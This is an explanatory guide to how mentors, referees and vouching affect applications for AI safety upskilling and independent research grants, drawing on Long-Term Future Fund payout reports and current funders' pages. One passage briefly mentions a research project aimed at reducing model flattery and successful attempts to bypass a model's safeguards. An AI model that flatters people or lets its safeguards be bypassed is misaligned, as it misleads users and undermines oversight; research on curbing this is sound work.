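# Mentors and references in applications for AI safety upskilling and research grants

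## What are these grants, and where do mentors and references come into an application?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people who want to enter the field have no employer or university to pay them while they learn, and some AI safety researchers work outside any institution. A handful of philanthropic funds make small grants to both groups. An upskilling grant, usually a stipend for some months, supports a person while they learn the skills the work needs. An independent research grant is a stipend for a person or small team doing research without an employer.

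The fullest public record of both comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in August 2026. In its later years, most of its grants concerned risks from AI. The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking body that is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

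In June 2022 the LTFF gave Conor McGlynn $17,220 to prepare for work in AI governance before a PhD in science and technology policy at Harvard. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 to continue studying the internal workings of decision transformers, a kind of neural network that chooses actions by treating a task as a sequence to predict. Both grants appear in a payout report (a fund's published list of grants, some with the evaluator's reasons) by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *April 2023*. The amounts vary a good deal. Two six-month stipends for alignment research, both from June 2022, were for $15,000 and $70,000, and one of the smallest grants was $1,400 towards an online course in reinforcement learning. Oliver Habryka, then one of the fund's managers, used industry pay minus 30 per cent as a starting point, and thought self-employed people should get somewhat more to cover costs such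 as health insurance. He was already rethinking that rule when the report came out.

Even the funder may consider a research grant of this kind a second choice to a job at an AI safety organisation. Thomas Larsen, the fund manager who evaluated Bloom's application, encouraged Bloom to apply for such jobs as well, because he thought people generally get more done inside an organisation. Those jobs are scarce, and the grant provided for the likely case that Bloom didn't get one.

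### Mentors, referees and vouching

Applicants for these grants often have a short track record, so the funder has to judge the person as well as the plan. Other people can help with that judgement in several ways, which applicants tend to confuse.

A mentor is an experienced researcher who agrees to guide the applicant's work during the grant. The mentor promises time and feedback, which can help catch problems with the project early. The mentor may have met the applicant only recently and know little about their earlier work.

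A referee is someone the grantmaker may ask about the applicant, and a reference is what the referee says about the applicant's past. In Bloom's case, a referee told the fund that Bloom had been among the top three participants in ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers, and was very motivated. That referee was not obliged to help with the research that followed.

A supervisor who wants to keep working with a former student can be both mentor and reference, but the two roles give the funder different information. The supervisor's willingness to spend an hour a week mentoring is only weak evidence that the student's last project was good, and a supervisor can praise that project without agreeing to supervise the next one.

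Vouching is broader than mentoring or serving as a reference. It covers any endorsement of an applicant by someone the grantmaker trusts, whether or not the applicant named that person. For example, a fund manager might ask a colleague who once shared an office with the applicant, and the applicant might never hear of it. In a comment under Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), a former fund manager complained that LTFF managers with little time "lean heavily on personal networks" and defer to other people's impressions of applicants.

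CEA describes part of how it handles references in *Funding Approved Organizer*, a form for a different group of applicants, people who run local effective altruism groups. References are optional on the form. CEA finds them most useful when they come from people in or near the movement whose work and thinking it is likely to know. If it already knows a referee, it may ask for their opinion without telling the applicant first, which it generally doesn't do with strangers. Applicants can ask CEA to wait by marking a referee as someone they still need to check with.

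### How the Long-Term Future Fund decided

The LTFF made more than 820 grants over its life, worth just under $35 million (Lowe Lundin, 2026, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). Most of the growth came after 2020. By Bergal's figures, the fund received 211 applications that year and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. From March 2022 to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Applications had roughly quadrupled, and the fund went from making about one grant for every six applications to three for every ten.

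*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, 2023) describes how the fund made decisions at the time. One fund manager, the application's principal investigator, assessed the grant's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then score it too. The fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded the funding bar.

The bar depended on the fund's income. It was 2.0 until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the field lost a large source of money. It was then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the first increase would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. An applicant with the same plan and referees could therefore succeed in one season and fail in the next.

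The scores were rough, since managers mostly tried to work out whether an application would clear the bar. Zhang and Parikh warn that scores far above or below it have little precision. Fund managers also worked part-time, generally three to ten hours a week by Bergal's account, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee. For most applications, one manager did the evaluation and the chair reviewed it, so one person's opinion could decide the outcome. With a bar of 2.9, an application with a single score of 3 passes, but if a second manager gives it a 2, the average drops to 2.5 and it fails.

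In this procedure, a reference could affect the outcome only by changing what the investigating manager, or occasionally a colleague, thought of the applicant. Neither a mentor nor a referee was worth a fixed number of points. It therefore mattered a great deal whether the manager knew the referee and had time to write to them.

### The closure, and the funders that remain

EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure and a successor fund on 11 August 2026. Parikh, who led the LTFF at the end, explained the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), speaking personally and acknowledging that other managers might disagree. One reason was that few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017, whereas several now run large programmes, including some for career transitions. Another was that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Parikh also cited friction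 with CEA, because some of the grants Parikh liked best, including those to individuals and for-profit companies, took disproportionate time and carried legal risk for the host organisation.

EA Funds did not give the new team the LTFF name. Parikh thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team had yet to earn that reputation. Trust in referees may not carry over either, because it is personal. A researcher whose recommendations the LTFF's managers trusted may be unknown to their successors.

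Some of those managers have stayed in grantmaking. The managers were to direct about three-quarters of the LTFF's remaining money, some $2.8 million, partly to people who had already applied and largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where many funders consider the same pool of applications. Some also planned to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which is now hosted by Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. The other quarter of the LTFF's money, about $0.9 million, was a seed grant for the successor, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF).

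TAIF has full-time staff under Lundin and takes applications from anyone. Its scope includes both individuals and training, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. But Lundin argues that the field already has plenty of support for developing people, including upskilling grants, and too little for starting organisations. Someone who wants six months to study is therefore eligible, but outside the fund's main focus.

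Two other funders fit that need better. Coefficient Giving, the large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has a programme that pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, self-study and periods of career exploration. Its *Apply for Funding* page still listed the programme as open in mid-November 2026. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers two suitable types of grant. In late November, its *Grants* page listed both as open at any time.

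| Programme | Status in late 2026 | Amount | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIF, run by EA Funds | Always open | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | No target given at launch |
| Lightcone Commons | Rolling, with a round about every three months | No set range | About two months after each deadline |
| Career development and transition funding, Coefficient Giving | Open | No set range | Aim of six weeks |
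| Career Transition Grants, BlueDot | Open | $20,000 to $200,000 | About two weeks |
| Rapid Grants, BlueDot | Open | Up to $20,000 | Five days on average |

The deadline for applications to Lightcone Commons falls two months before each set of recommendations, as Oliver Habryka explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). The second set is due around 23 January 2027, so its deadline was in late November. An application sent in December would wait until about April, unless someone with a budget for immediate grants funds it sooner.

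The AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to put about $2 million into the platform's first round, so applying there is one way to reach the fund. Applicants on Manifund, a funding website, post their requests publicly, and new requests were appearing in June 2026.

### What the current funders ask for

None of these funders' published requirements includes a named mentor or a letter of reference. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* page has the most detailed list: a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page, a two-page CV and academic transcripts. The list ends with "a few other questions" that appear only on the form, and these could include a request for referees. Coefficient Giving may also ask for more information or hold a short video interview.

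BlueDot is the only one of these funders to mention references explicitly. Applicants for a Career Transition Grant prepare evidence of recent work, samples, milestones, a budget and an account of how the work could reduce catastrophic risk. If an application looks promising, BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* page says it may ask a follow-up question, seek expert input or "contact a reference", but only where the answer could materially affect the decision. A strong reference therefore cannot save an application that fails the first reading. Neither Career Transition Grants nor Rapid Grants require applicants to have taken a BlueDot course. However, BlueDot says course participants, alumni and facilitators have a better chance of getting a Rapid Grant, so familiarity with the funder helps even without a reference.

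Lightcone Commons requires four sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. There is no separate section for referees. "Who is involved?" is the natural place to name a mentor, and applicants can also add people who know their work there, since they may structure the answer as they like.

TAIF's page gives its scope and grant sizes but not the questions on its application form, so applicants have to open the form to learn whether they will be asked for a mentor or referees. The same is true of Manifund, because its public requests don't show everything applicants may be asked for.

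Funders differ on who else may read an application. The LTFF passed applications to other funders only with the applicant's permission, and Parikh applied the same rule to transfers to Lightcone Commons and TAIF when the fund closed. Applicants to Coefficient Giving agree that it may show their applications to outside advisors. In May 2026 it also began a period of several weeks in which it evaluated applications jointly with BlueDot. On Lightcone Commons, every participating funder can read every application. Habryka's team has also imported live applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and hopes to share more with other funders.

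Wider sharing saves applicants from writing the same thing several times. It also raises the chance that a reader already knows the applicant or their named mentor and can pass on a good or bad opinion. In *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, a guest manager at EA Funds advised applicants who have approached several funders to tell each of them about the others, since the funders may well discuss the application with each other.

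## How much does a recommendation or a named mentor change the decision?

In a few documented cases, other people's opinions decided whether the LTFF made a grant, or how large it was. Most of these cases involved research that the fund manager couldn't judge, or an applicant the manager barely knew. A keen mentor usually didn't persuade managers who had read a proposal and found it unexciting.

Grantmakers look to other people for an opinion on work they can't assess themselves, warnings that an application wouldn't contain, and some assurance that the applicant will have guidance.

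### Opinions on work the evaluator can't assess

Alexander Turner's first grant is the clearest example of recommendations changing a decision. In 2019 Turner, a PhD student in computer science, asked for money to spend more time on alignment research. He had been working on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka admired how Turner worked: he had publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, asked for feedback early, and quickly produced new results. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment. He recommended $30,000 only after talking to researchers he trusted who were excited about the work. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report, *April 2019* (2019), that without their endorsement he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least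 not one so large.

Endorsements had got Turner his first grant, but by 2023 his results had made them much less important. The fund approved $220,000 for a further year of research, although Habryka still disagreed with the direction Turner had chosen. Turner had done high-quality work within that direction and had produced more insight than Habryka expected. Habryka now ranked the fund's grants to Turner among its best of recent years.

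Vanessa Kosoy's $100,000 grant depended more on other people's opinions. It covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years of mathematical research on alignment, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, paid the other half. Habryka had engaged relatively little with the technically dense central research programme and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply. He had positive references for Kosoy, whose comments in online discussions had struck him as perceptive. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, he describes himself as "substantially deferring to other people" and says he doesn't particularly trust his own predictions about the work.

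The people a fund manager consults may be strangers to the applicant. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists a $17,000 grant to an unnamed recipient for research on the security of new biotechnology. Linch Zhang, who evaluated it, asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked the academic's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both liked the approach and thought the applicant was suited to it. Zhang made the grant but had to defer to these advisers more than Zhang would have liked, and thought the work carried significant risks even if done well.

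References also helped a four-person team that received $167,480 in the period covered by the April 2023 report. The team wanted to extend a paper by Colin Burns and colleagues on finding a pattern inside a language model that tracks whether a statement is true. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, thought the method might improve the monitoring of AI systems but wouldn't solve the underlying problem. He found the team's ideas reasonable but not amazing. Its members had published several papers, but none had an established research record. Strong references from Burns and from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made Larsen "a lot more excited".

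Burns was well placed to judge whether the team understood the method, so his reference is more informative than general praise from someone better known. Larsen also had some work to look at, because the team had begun to replicate the paper at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. His account doesn't show whether the team would have failed without the references.

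Larsen could judge Joseph Bloom's research directly. In explaining the grant, Larsen first cites Bloom's finding, a set of circuits in a small decision transformer, and the quality of the write-up. He mentions the reference from ARENA later, as supporting evidence.

For a small upskilling grant, a generally good impression could be enough. In 2019 Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before a PhD. Habryka had heard generally positive reviews of Lummis but hadn't had time to look into them. The fund had also paid for an event Lummis ran, and attendees had spoken well of it. Habryka was less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended that round, but he accepted the uncertainty partly because it was the smallest grant of the round and seemed unlikely to do much damage.

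### Warnings

Applicants rarely mention why another funder turned them down. This exposes funders to adverse selection, because better-informed funders have already rejected a disproportionate number of the projects still looking for money. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang, 2023) describes about ten such cases, mostly from the LTFF. ("Longtermist" grants aim to improve the distant future.) Zhang changed some details and merged some cases to protect the applicants.

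In one case, another grantmaker had already rejected the applicant and told Zhang about serious doubts over the project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could do a lot of harm. In another, a fellow manager had heard rumours about an applicant, and Zhang investigated and found enough to decide against funding. Zhang says such an investigation can find things like credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or broken contracts. Some warnings came from the fund's own files, for example when a previous grant had produced no results and the applicant hadn't explained why.

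Experts could also cast doubt on a claim that had sounded convincing. An academic described a project as a new line of research, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was a common one. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from the perspective of a different discipline, but an acquaintance Zhang consulted said the applicant's published work lacked rigour by that discipline's standards.

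Endorsements didn't always protect an application from this scrutiny. One application had several endorsements from members of the effective altruism community, but Zhang's colleagues couldn't see how the proposed work differed from ordinary research on making AI systems more capable. Some donors acted on endorsements that didn't exist. They told an LTFF manager they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would do so, only more slowly, but the manager found that the LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

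Caution can also delay funding unnecessarily. Zhang once started looking into minor concerns about an applicant, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the person, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later became reasonably sure that none of the concerns had been justified.

How hard a funder should look for warning signs depends on how much harm its worst grants could do. A commenter under Zhang's post gave two invented examples of 100 projects each. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 achieve nothing, so funding all 100 yields a net gain of 600. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding them all yields a net loss of 1,000. The commenter suspected that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, which favours lighter screening. A stipend for six months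 of study can rarely do harm on the scale of the second example, so a funder has less reason to investigate it at length, though evidence of dishonesty would still matter.

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a post circulating by April 2026, calls adverse selection "extremely important" for grantmakers and attributes most of it to the winner's curse. If one funder rates a project more highly than other funders do, their lower ratings are evidence that it has overrated the project. An applicant whom several funders have rejected therefore has more to gain from a well-informed referee, who can explain what those funders missed.

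### A mentor's promise of guidance

A mentor was the main reason for a $45,000 grant to Aysajan Eziz in late 2021, for a nine-month apprenticeship with John Wentworth. Habryka had little information about Eziz, but he thought Wentworth's alignment research was among the most promising anywhere and wanted more people to work on it (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, 2021).

Other managers shared that opinion of Wentworth. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that four of the fund's six managers had given Wentworth's own application the highest possible score earlier in the year. Few applicants will find a mentor whom their funder rates so highly.

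A mentor's record could even persuade a manager to fund a project he had doubts about. David Reber received $3,273 in 2021 to build a demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen and colleagues had described in theory. The evaluator, Evan Hubinger, suspected that the theory's guarantees would not hold in modern AI systems. But he believed that researchers with a strong record should have "a sort of tenure", meaning support for whatever they find most promising. He applied this to Reber because Reber would work directly with Cohen, who was enthusiastic when Hubinger spoke to him. Hubinger said the grant's small size wasn't a very large factor in his decision.

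Mentoring also eased a general worry about people working alone. Adam Gleave set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. But he supported a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, who was moving into alignment from theoretical computer science. Hubinger was already informally mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week, and Gleave thought this would provide accountability and a second perspective. He also gave weight to Shimi's PhD and his plan to find a job at an organisation. Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion.

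An institution could provide similar reassurance. Hubinger was only moderately excited by an anonymous applicant's $33,000 project on learning from human preferences, but his opinion rose significantly because the applicant would collaborate closely with people at an established safety organisation where they had worked before.

Marc-Everin Carauleanu got a grant in the same round although the managers barely knew of him and he had little record in AI safety. He asked for $2,491 to study how altruism evolved in humans and what that might mean for alignment. Hubinger found the idea exciting and thought it showed good research judgement, and a conversation with Carauleanu strengthened that impression. There was still a personal connection, since Hubinger had some experience with Carauleanu's collaborator.

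By 2023 the fund had less money for each good application, and a well-known mentor was often not enough to get an applicant a grant. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, Zhang describes a common kind of borderline applicant, who is either close to finishing a degree at a leading university or a recent graduate. The applicant might have a fairly prominent researcher as a mentor and want 6 to 12 months' pay for a project. The mentor is excited about the project, but the fund managers and some of their advisers are not.

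Zhang thought the typical application of this kind would score a little below 2.5, at a time when the bar had just risen to 2.9. Zhang said more dedication, a stronger record or signs of exceptional talent would help, but didn't mention a more enthusiastic mentor.

The same article includes invented applications modelled on real ones, one of them from a "highly-recommended" graduate with a PhD in theoretical computer science who wants $55,000 for a year of independent research. The fund would have supported this person even if it had only $100,000 to spend in six months. The PhD and the topic may explain much of the difference, and the recommendation adds to a strong record that the typical mentee lacks.

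Borderline cases from 2024 follow the same pattern. The Long-Term Future Fund published a fictionalised list of projects at or just below its funding bar, including a $40,000 study of how coalitions form in AI governance. That application was borderline even though respected AI policy researchers were to mentor the applicant, who had also led technical research teams and produced more than 50 long interviews on emerging technology.

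Eziz and the typical 2023 mentee both had a mentor who wanted the work done. But Eziz's evaluator also believed in the mentor's research, and the fund had a lower bar at the time. An applicant therefore gains more from a mentor whose judgement the funder trusts on that subject than from one who is merely well known.

### What a reference can do to a score

Fund managers differed in how much weight they gave to an applicant's past work and endorsements, so the same reference could help more or less depending on who read the application. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, gives the example of a project that no manager finds promising on its merits, but whose applicant has done useful work before or has endorsements from people who have.

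In the same discussion, someone asked what the managers looked for in junior applicants who wanted to do independent research on AI governance. One manager said that access to high-quality mentors and experience with fairly independent research were both pluses, because applicants with them were less likely to lose direction or become depressed. Another said it depended a lot on whether the proposal or the person seemed promising.

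At that time, about two or three people typically scored an application, and more did so when it was close to the funding bar. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what a reference could change:

| | Manager A | Manager B | Manager C | Average | Result with a bar of 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reference | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.67 | Rejected |
| After a strong reference persuades B | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Funded |

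If a reference persuades one of the three managers to raise their score by a point, the average rises by a third of a point. In this example, that would change the outcome only for an application that averaged between about 2.57 and 2.9. An application averaging 2.3, like that of Zhang's typical mentee, would reach only 2.63 and still fail. A reference that persuaded all three managers to add a point would raise the average by a full point, so it helps if more than one of them reads it and trusts the referee.

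A warning can lower a promising application's score more than a recommendation can raise it. On a scale from −5 to +5, a manager who has given a 3 can add at most two points but can take away eight. If one of three managers changes a 3 to a −3 because of a warning, the average drops by two points, which is enough to make almost any application fail.

One enthusiastic fund manager could matter more than several mildly positive ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a general policy of leaning towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, on the theory that individual enthusiasm identifies exceptional projects better than consensus does. The fund gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for the AI safety field, although two of the three managers who examined the application in detail weren't convinced it met the bar. A reference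 is therefore most useful when it gives one manager a specific reason to argue for the applicant.

### How well recommendations predict performance

These cases are seriously limited as evidence because the payout reports cover only successful applicants. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the LTFF accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3 per cent) and published no individual explanations for the other 666. Some of those applicants may have had excellent references, but it's impossible to tell how many from the managers' accounts. Managers also can't be certain what they would have decided without a particular endorsement. The reports show that references sometimes mattered, but their average effect is unknown.

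Measuring the effect of a reference would require comparing similar applications with and without one. *The Impact of Letters of Recommendation on UC Berkeley Admissions*, a study of the 2016–17 admissions round, used two methods that a funder could copy. One compared readers' evaluations of the same applicants with and without letters. The other compared admissions decisions for applicants just above and just below the cut-off for an invitation to send letters. The LTFF's reports contain no such comparison.

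References can sway a funder's decision without predicting how the applicant will do, and there are good reasons to doubt that funders should rely on them. Applicants choose their own referees, as NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out, and people who could write only a weak letter often decline. The letters that remain may reflect the writer's personality more than the applicant's ability. A grantmaker who contacts people the applicant didn't name avoids some of this bias.

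Research on this question comes mainly from universities. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) combined earlier studies because comparatively little was known about how well letters predict grades, performance ratings, degree completion and research productivity. Its subtitle, "Reasons for hope", is guarded. These outcomes are only partly relevant to grants, because a funder choosing independent researchers cares much more about research productivity than about grades.

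In *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017) followed 280 students who began biomedical PhDs at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010 and counted their publications up to July 2016. As part of each application, three referees, typically former research supervisors, were asked to rate the student from 1 (exceptional) to 5 (below average). The analysis of references included the 251 students with all three ratings.

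Students who went on to publish at least three papers as first author had an average rating of 1.60. The average was 1.93 for students who had contributed to papers but never as first author, and 1.82 for those who had published nothing. Only the difference between 1.60 and 1.93 was statistically significant. Test scores, undergraduate grades, months of earlier research and interview ratings didn't distinguish the most productive students from the least productive.

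This suggests that references from people who have supervised the applicant's research are useful, but the effect was modest. A third of a point separated the groups, and ratings within each group typically varied by more than that, so many students with excellent references published little. The average rating for the whole sample was 1.74, between the top two grades. When nearly everyone receives high praise, a funder learns very little from a referee who calls an applicant excellent, and more from a specific comparison, such as Bloom's place in the top three of his course.

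The sample also included only admitted students who enrolled, so we don't know whether references would separate strong from weak candidates better among all applicants. And a PhD lasts years, while many of these grants last months and go to people with no previous research supervisor to ask for a reference.

Whether the reader knows the referee may also matter. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) analysed admissions to economics PhDs from 2013 to 2019. Referees who wrote several letters had more influence on decisions than those who wrote only one, and their evaluations were more informative. This gives grantmakers some reason to pay more attention to referees they have heard from before, because they can compare the new recommendation with earlier ones. A first-time referee can make up part of the difference by describing exactly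 what the applicant did and how it compared with the work of others at the same stage.

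## How can an applicant without contacts find a credible mentor or referee?

A good referee has watched the applicant work and can say what they did. The referee may be a course instructor, manager or collaborator the funder has never heard of, so most applicants already know a possible referee even if they know nobody in AI safety. Finding a mentor usually takes longer, because a mentor has to understand the subject and have time to spare.

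### What makes support credible

In November 2019 the LTFF gave Vojtěch Kovařík $43,000 to spend a year moving into AI safety from mathematics and game theory. He had just finished an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that has since closed. Habryka (2019) reports that an FHI researcher, whom he doesn't name, told the fund Kovařík had done well there, and that this made it seem right to let him try. The reference mattered because it came from someone who had seen the internship.

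A famous researcher who had met Kovařík once at a conference could have said only that he seemed bright. A grantmaker who follows up will want to know which parts of a project the applicant did alone, what went wrong and how the work compared with other people's. Someone who barely knows the applicant can't answer these questions, and a vague reply from someone famous may make the funder wonder why nobody who knows the applicant better was available.

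Numerical comparisons are also easy to check. If a referee calls the applicant "the best of the eight interns I've supervised", the funder can ask the referee about the other seven interns.

It also helps if the applicant doesn't choose which opinions the funder hears. Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, a therapist who worked with people in high-impact jobs, received $40,000 in the same round. Clients sent testimonials to the fund through a separate channel, so Pourtahmaseb-Sasi couldn't leave out the bad ones, and Habryka counted them among the key evidence for the grant. An applicant for a research grant could similarly offer contact details for everyone on a past project and let the funder choose whom to contact.

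Standing matters more for a mentor, because the funder is partly relying on the mentor's judgement of what is worth doing. Joe Collman received $10,000 for a solo project, to be guided by the AI researcher David Krueger, on AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Habryka recommended the grant "mostly on the basis of referrals and testimonials". He trusted Krueger in large part because Krueger had collaborated with people at FHI, DeepMind and elsewhere whom Habryka already trusted. If a funder is unlikely to know a mentor, the applicant can add a line about the mentor's papers and collaborators, so that the funder has somebody to ask.

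### Where to find them

Introductory courses and reading groups are the easiest place to start. A facilitator who has spent several weeks reading someone's exercises and hearing them argue can describe how that person thinks, though usually not how they do research. A participant who may want a reference later should finish the course project and ask the facilitator to comment on it, so that they have something specific to remember.

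Part-time mentored projects give the mentor more to judge. SPAR, a research programme that people can join remotely, lists each project with its mentor's name and employer. For spring 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI offered a project on how an international agreement might monitor AI chip production. David Demitri Africa of the UK AI Security Institute offered one on making a model's internal attention patterns more consistent, in the hope of reducing flattery and successful attempts to bypass its safeguards. Someone from a policy background could plausibly do the first, while the second needs experience of training models. Applicants can use these descriptions to address the mentor's question, which is much easier than guessing what a stranger might want to supervise.

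AI Safety Camp participants work in teams. The organisers' plan for the fourth camp, which the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) supported with $41,000, was for 25 to 30 participants to form teams at a workshop of three or four days, work together online for several weeks, and then meet for a retreat of about a week, with mentoring to follow. The organisers noted that mentoring individuals takes more of experts' time than guiding a team. But an adviser to a whole team may not know who did what, so a participant who wants a reference should take charge of an identifiable part of the project and present it personally.

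Funders may already have contacts in such programmes. Before the LTFF gave the camp another $29,000 that November, Habryka wrote to more of its past participants and heard mostly positive things.

MATS began as a larger attempt to solve the same shortage. Bergal and colleagues report that in June 2022 the LTFF gave $316,000 to the programme, then an eight-week course called SERI MATS. The same sum would have paid for seven apprenticeships like the one Aysajan Eziz had arranged with John Wentworth for $45,000. When apprenticeships are arranged individually, each newcomer has to find a willing mentor, and each mentor has to sort through requests from strangers. A programme can recruit the mentors and compare the applicants together.

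Selective programmes such as MATS, ARENA and Pivotal, which runs research fellowships, can provide both a mentor and a later referee. But an applicant must first persuade the organisers or a mentor to accept them without the reference that the programme could later provide. Acceptance rates vary by intake and often by mentor, so a programme's overall rate can be a poor guide to an applicant's chances with a particular mentor.

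Being rejected by a programme is weaker evidence against an applicant than it may seem. In a Long-Term Future Fund Q&A in December 2020, a participant argued that entry-level AI safety jobs were so competitive that a rejection wasn't a strong sign someone would have done badly. Asya Bergal agreed. Adam Gleave, another fund manager, said extremely talented people were failing to get AI PhD places that they would surely have won a few years earlier. It makes sense to apply to several programmes at once and start a small project while waiting.

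### Starting with someone's research

An applicant can also approach a researcher by building on their results. The team that received a reference from Collin Burns had been replicating and extending his paper, so he had a direct reason to look at their work. Daniel Demski's $30,000 grant in 2019 grew out of conversations at a MIRI summer programme the year before. Those conversations led to a joint paper on the foundations of decision theory, and Demski included a very rough draft in his application. Habryka contacted several researchers who were excited about Demski's ideas.

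For an applicant who has not done such a programme, a sensible first project is to reproduce one result from a recent paper, change one condition and write a few pages on what happens. The paper's author can check this quickly because they know what the result should look like. A failure to reproduce it may interest them more than a success, provided the write-up gives enough detail to find the cause. The PhD student who ran the experiments is often better to write to than the head of the laboratory, and may have more time.

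A good comment on a paper or post can start the same kind of exchange, but even after a long conversation, a referee who has seen none of the applicant's work will have little to describe.

### Supervisors and employers outside the field

A supervisor in another subject can say whether the applicant finishes projects, copes with setbacks and needs close management, but probably can't judge whether the proposed work matters for AI safety. It helps to have a second person address that.

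Alexander Siegenfeld had this combination when the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $20,000 to study how to model complex systems at several scales. He was a fifth-year physics student at MIT. His adviser, Yaneer Bar-Yam, worked on complex systems, and a MIRI researcher, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had separately recommended that the fund support him. Siegenfeld also planned to have MIRI researchers evaluate the resulting paper. A student who is early enough in a degree can get the second opinion from a co-supervisor. A PhD student at Oxford, whom the fund lists as Sören M., studied machine learning with a co-supervisor from FHI, Allan Dafoe, so that he could work on AI strategy. He expected several joint meetings a month.

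Employers can also help. Kyle Fish had spent several years researching clean meat before the LTFF gave him $30,000 for a report on technical projects in biosecurity. Habryka thought that research had given Fish much of the relevant biotechnology background, but the fund also asked biosecurity researchers it trusted about the project and Fish's skills. A software engineer moving into AI safety could name a manager who has seen their code and a researcher who has read their proposal.

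### Asking someone to be a mentor

Judging by these cases, the best request is short, comes with finished work and asks for a limited amount of time. An applicant might write: "I reproduced the main experiment in your March paper on a smaller model. The effect disappears when I reword the prompts, and I've attached three pages on why I think that happens. I'm applying for six months' funding to test this properly. If I get it, could we talk for an hour every two weeks for the first three months?"

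That amounts to six or seven hours of conversation, and a busy researcher can quickly decide whether they have time for that. "Would you mentor me?" could mean anything from one call to a year of supervision, so a cautious person will refuse. Someone who can't spare six hours may still agree to comment on the plan once. That is useful, but it would be inaccurate for the application to call them a mentor.

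If the researcher agrees, the applicant should confirm the arrangement in writing. A few lines can cover how often they will meet, when the arrangement ends, whether the mentor will read drafts, and whether the mentoring depends on getting the grant. The mentor should also agree to the wording that will appear in the application, especially on Lightcone Commons, where every participating funder can read it.

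The Long-Term Future Fund described such an arrangement when it gave Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel $30,000 for about a year and a half of mathematical research on AI safety. After an internship at MIRI, he was to stay in regular contact with its researchers, report his progress and receive feedback. A funder can picture this more easily than the mentoring in a proposal that only lists an adviser's name.

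### Briefing a referee

A referee who last worked with the applicant two years ago will need reminding. The applicant can send the proposal, the dates and subject of their work together, and a sentence on what the funder is trying to decide. It helps to add which question this referee is best placed to answer, such as whether the applicant can work for months without supervision. The applicant shouldn't draft the reference, because its value comes from being someone else's account.

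Asking "Do you know my work well enough to discuss it in detail?" gives a lukewarm person an easy way to decline. It's also worth asking about reservations, because a referee will probably share them with the funder if asked. If the referee thinks the applicant writes up results too slowly, for example, the applicant can address this in the plan, perhaps with fixed dates for drafts. The referee should also know roughly when the funder may contact them, because some funders decide within days.

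Both should disclose any personal or financial tie. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) expected this of its own managers. When one of them, Alex Zhu, recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn to improve his technical skills, Lynn was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs. The fund published the connection, and Habryka added a separate assessment of Lynn to compensate for it. Zhu also disclosed a friendship with Siegenfeld dating from their undergraduate years. At the time, managers noted such ties beside the application in a shared spreadsheet, and their colleagues decided whether the manager with the tie should withdraw from voting.

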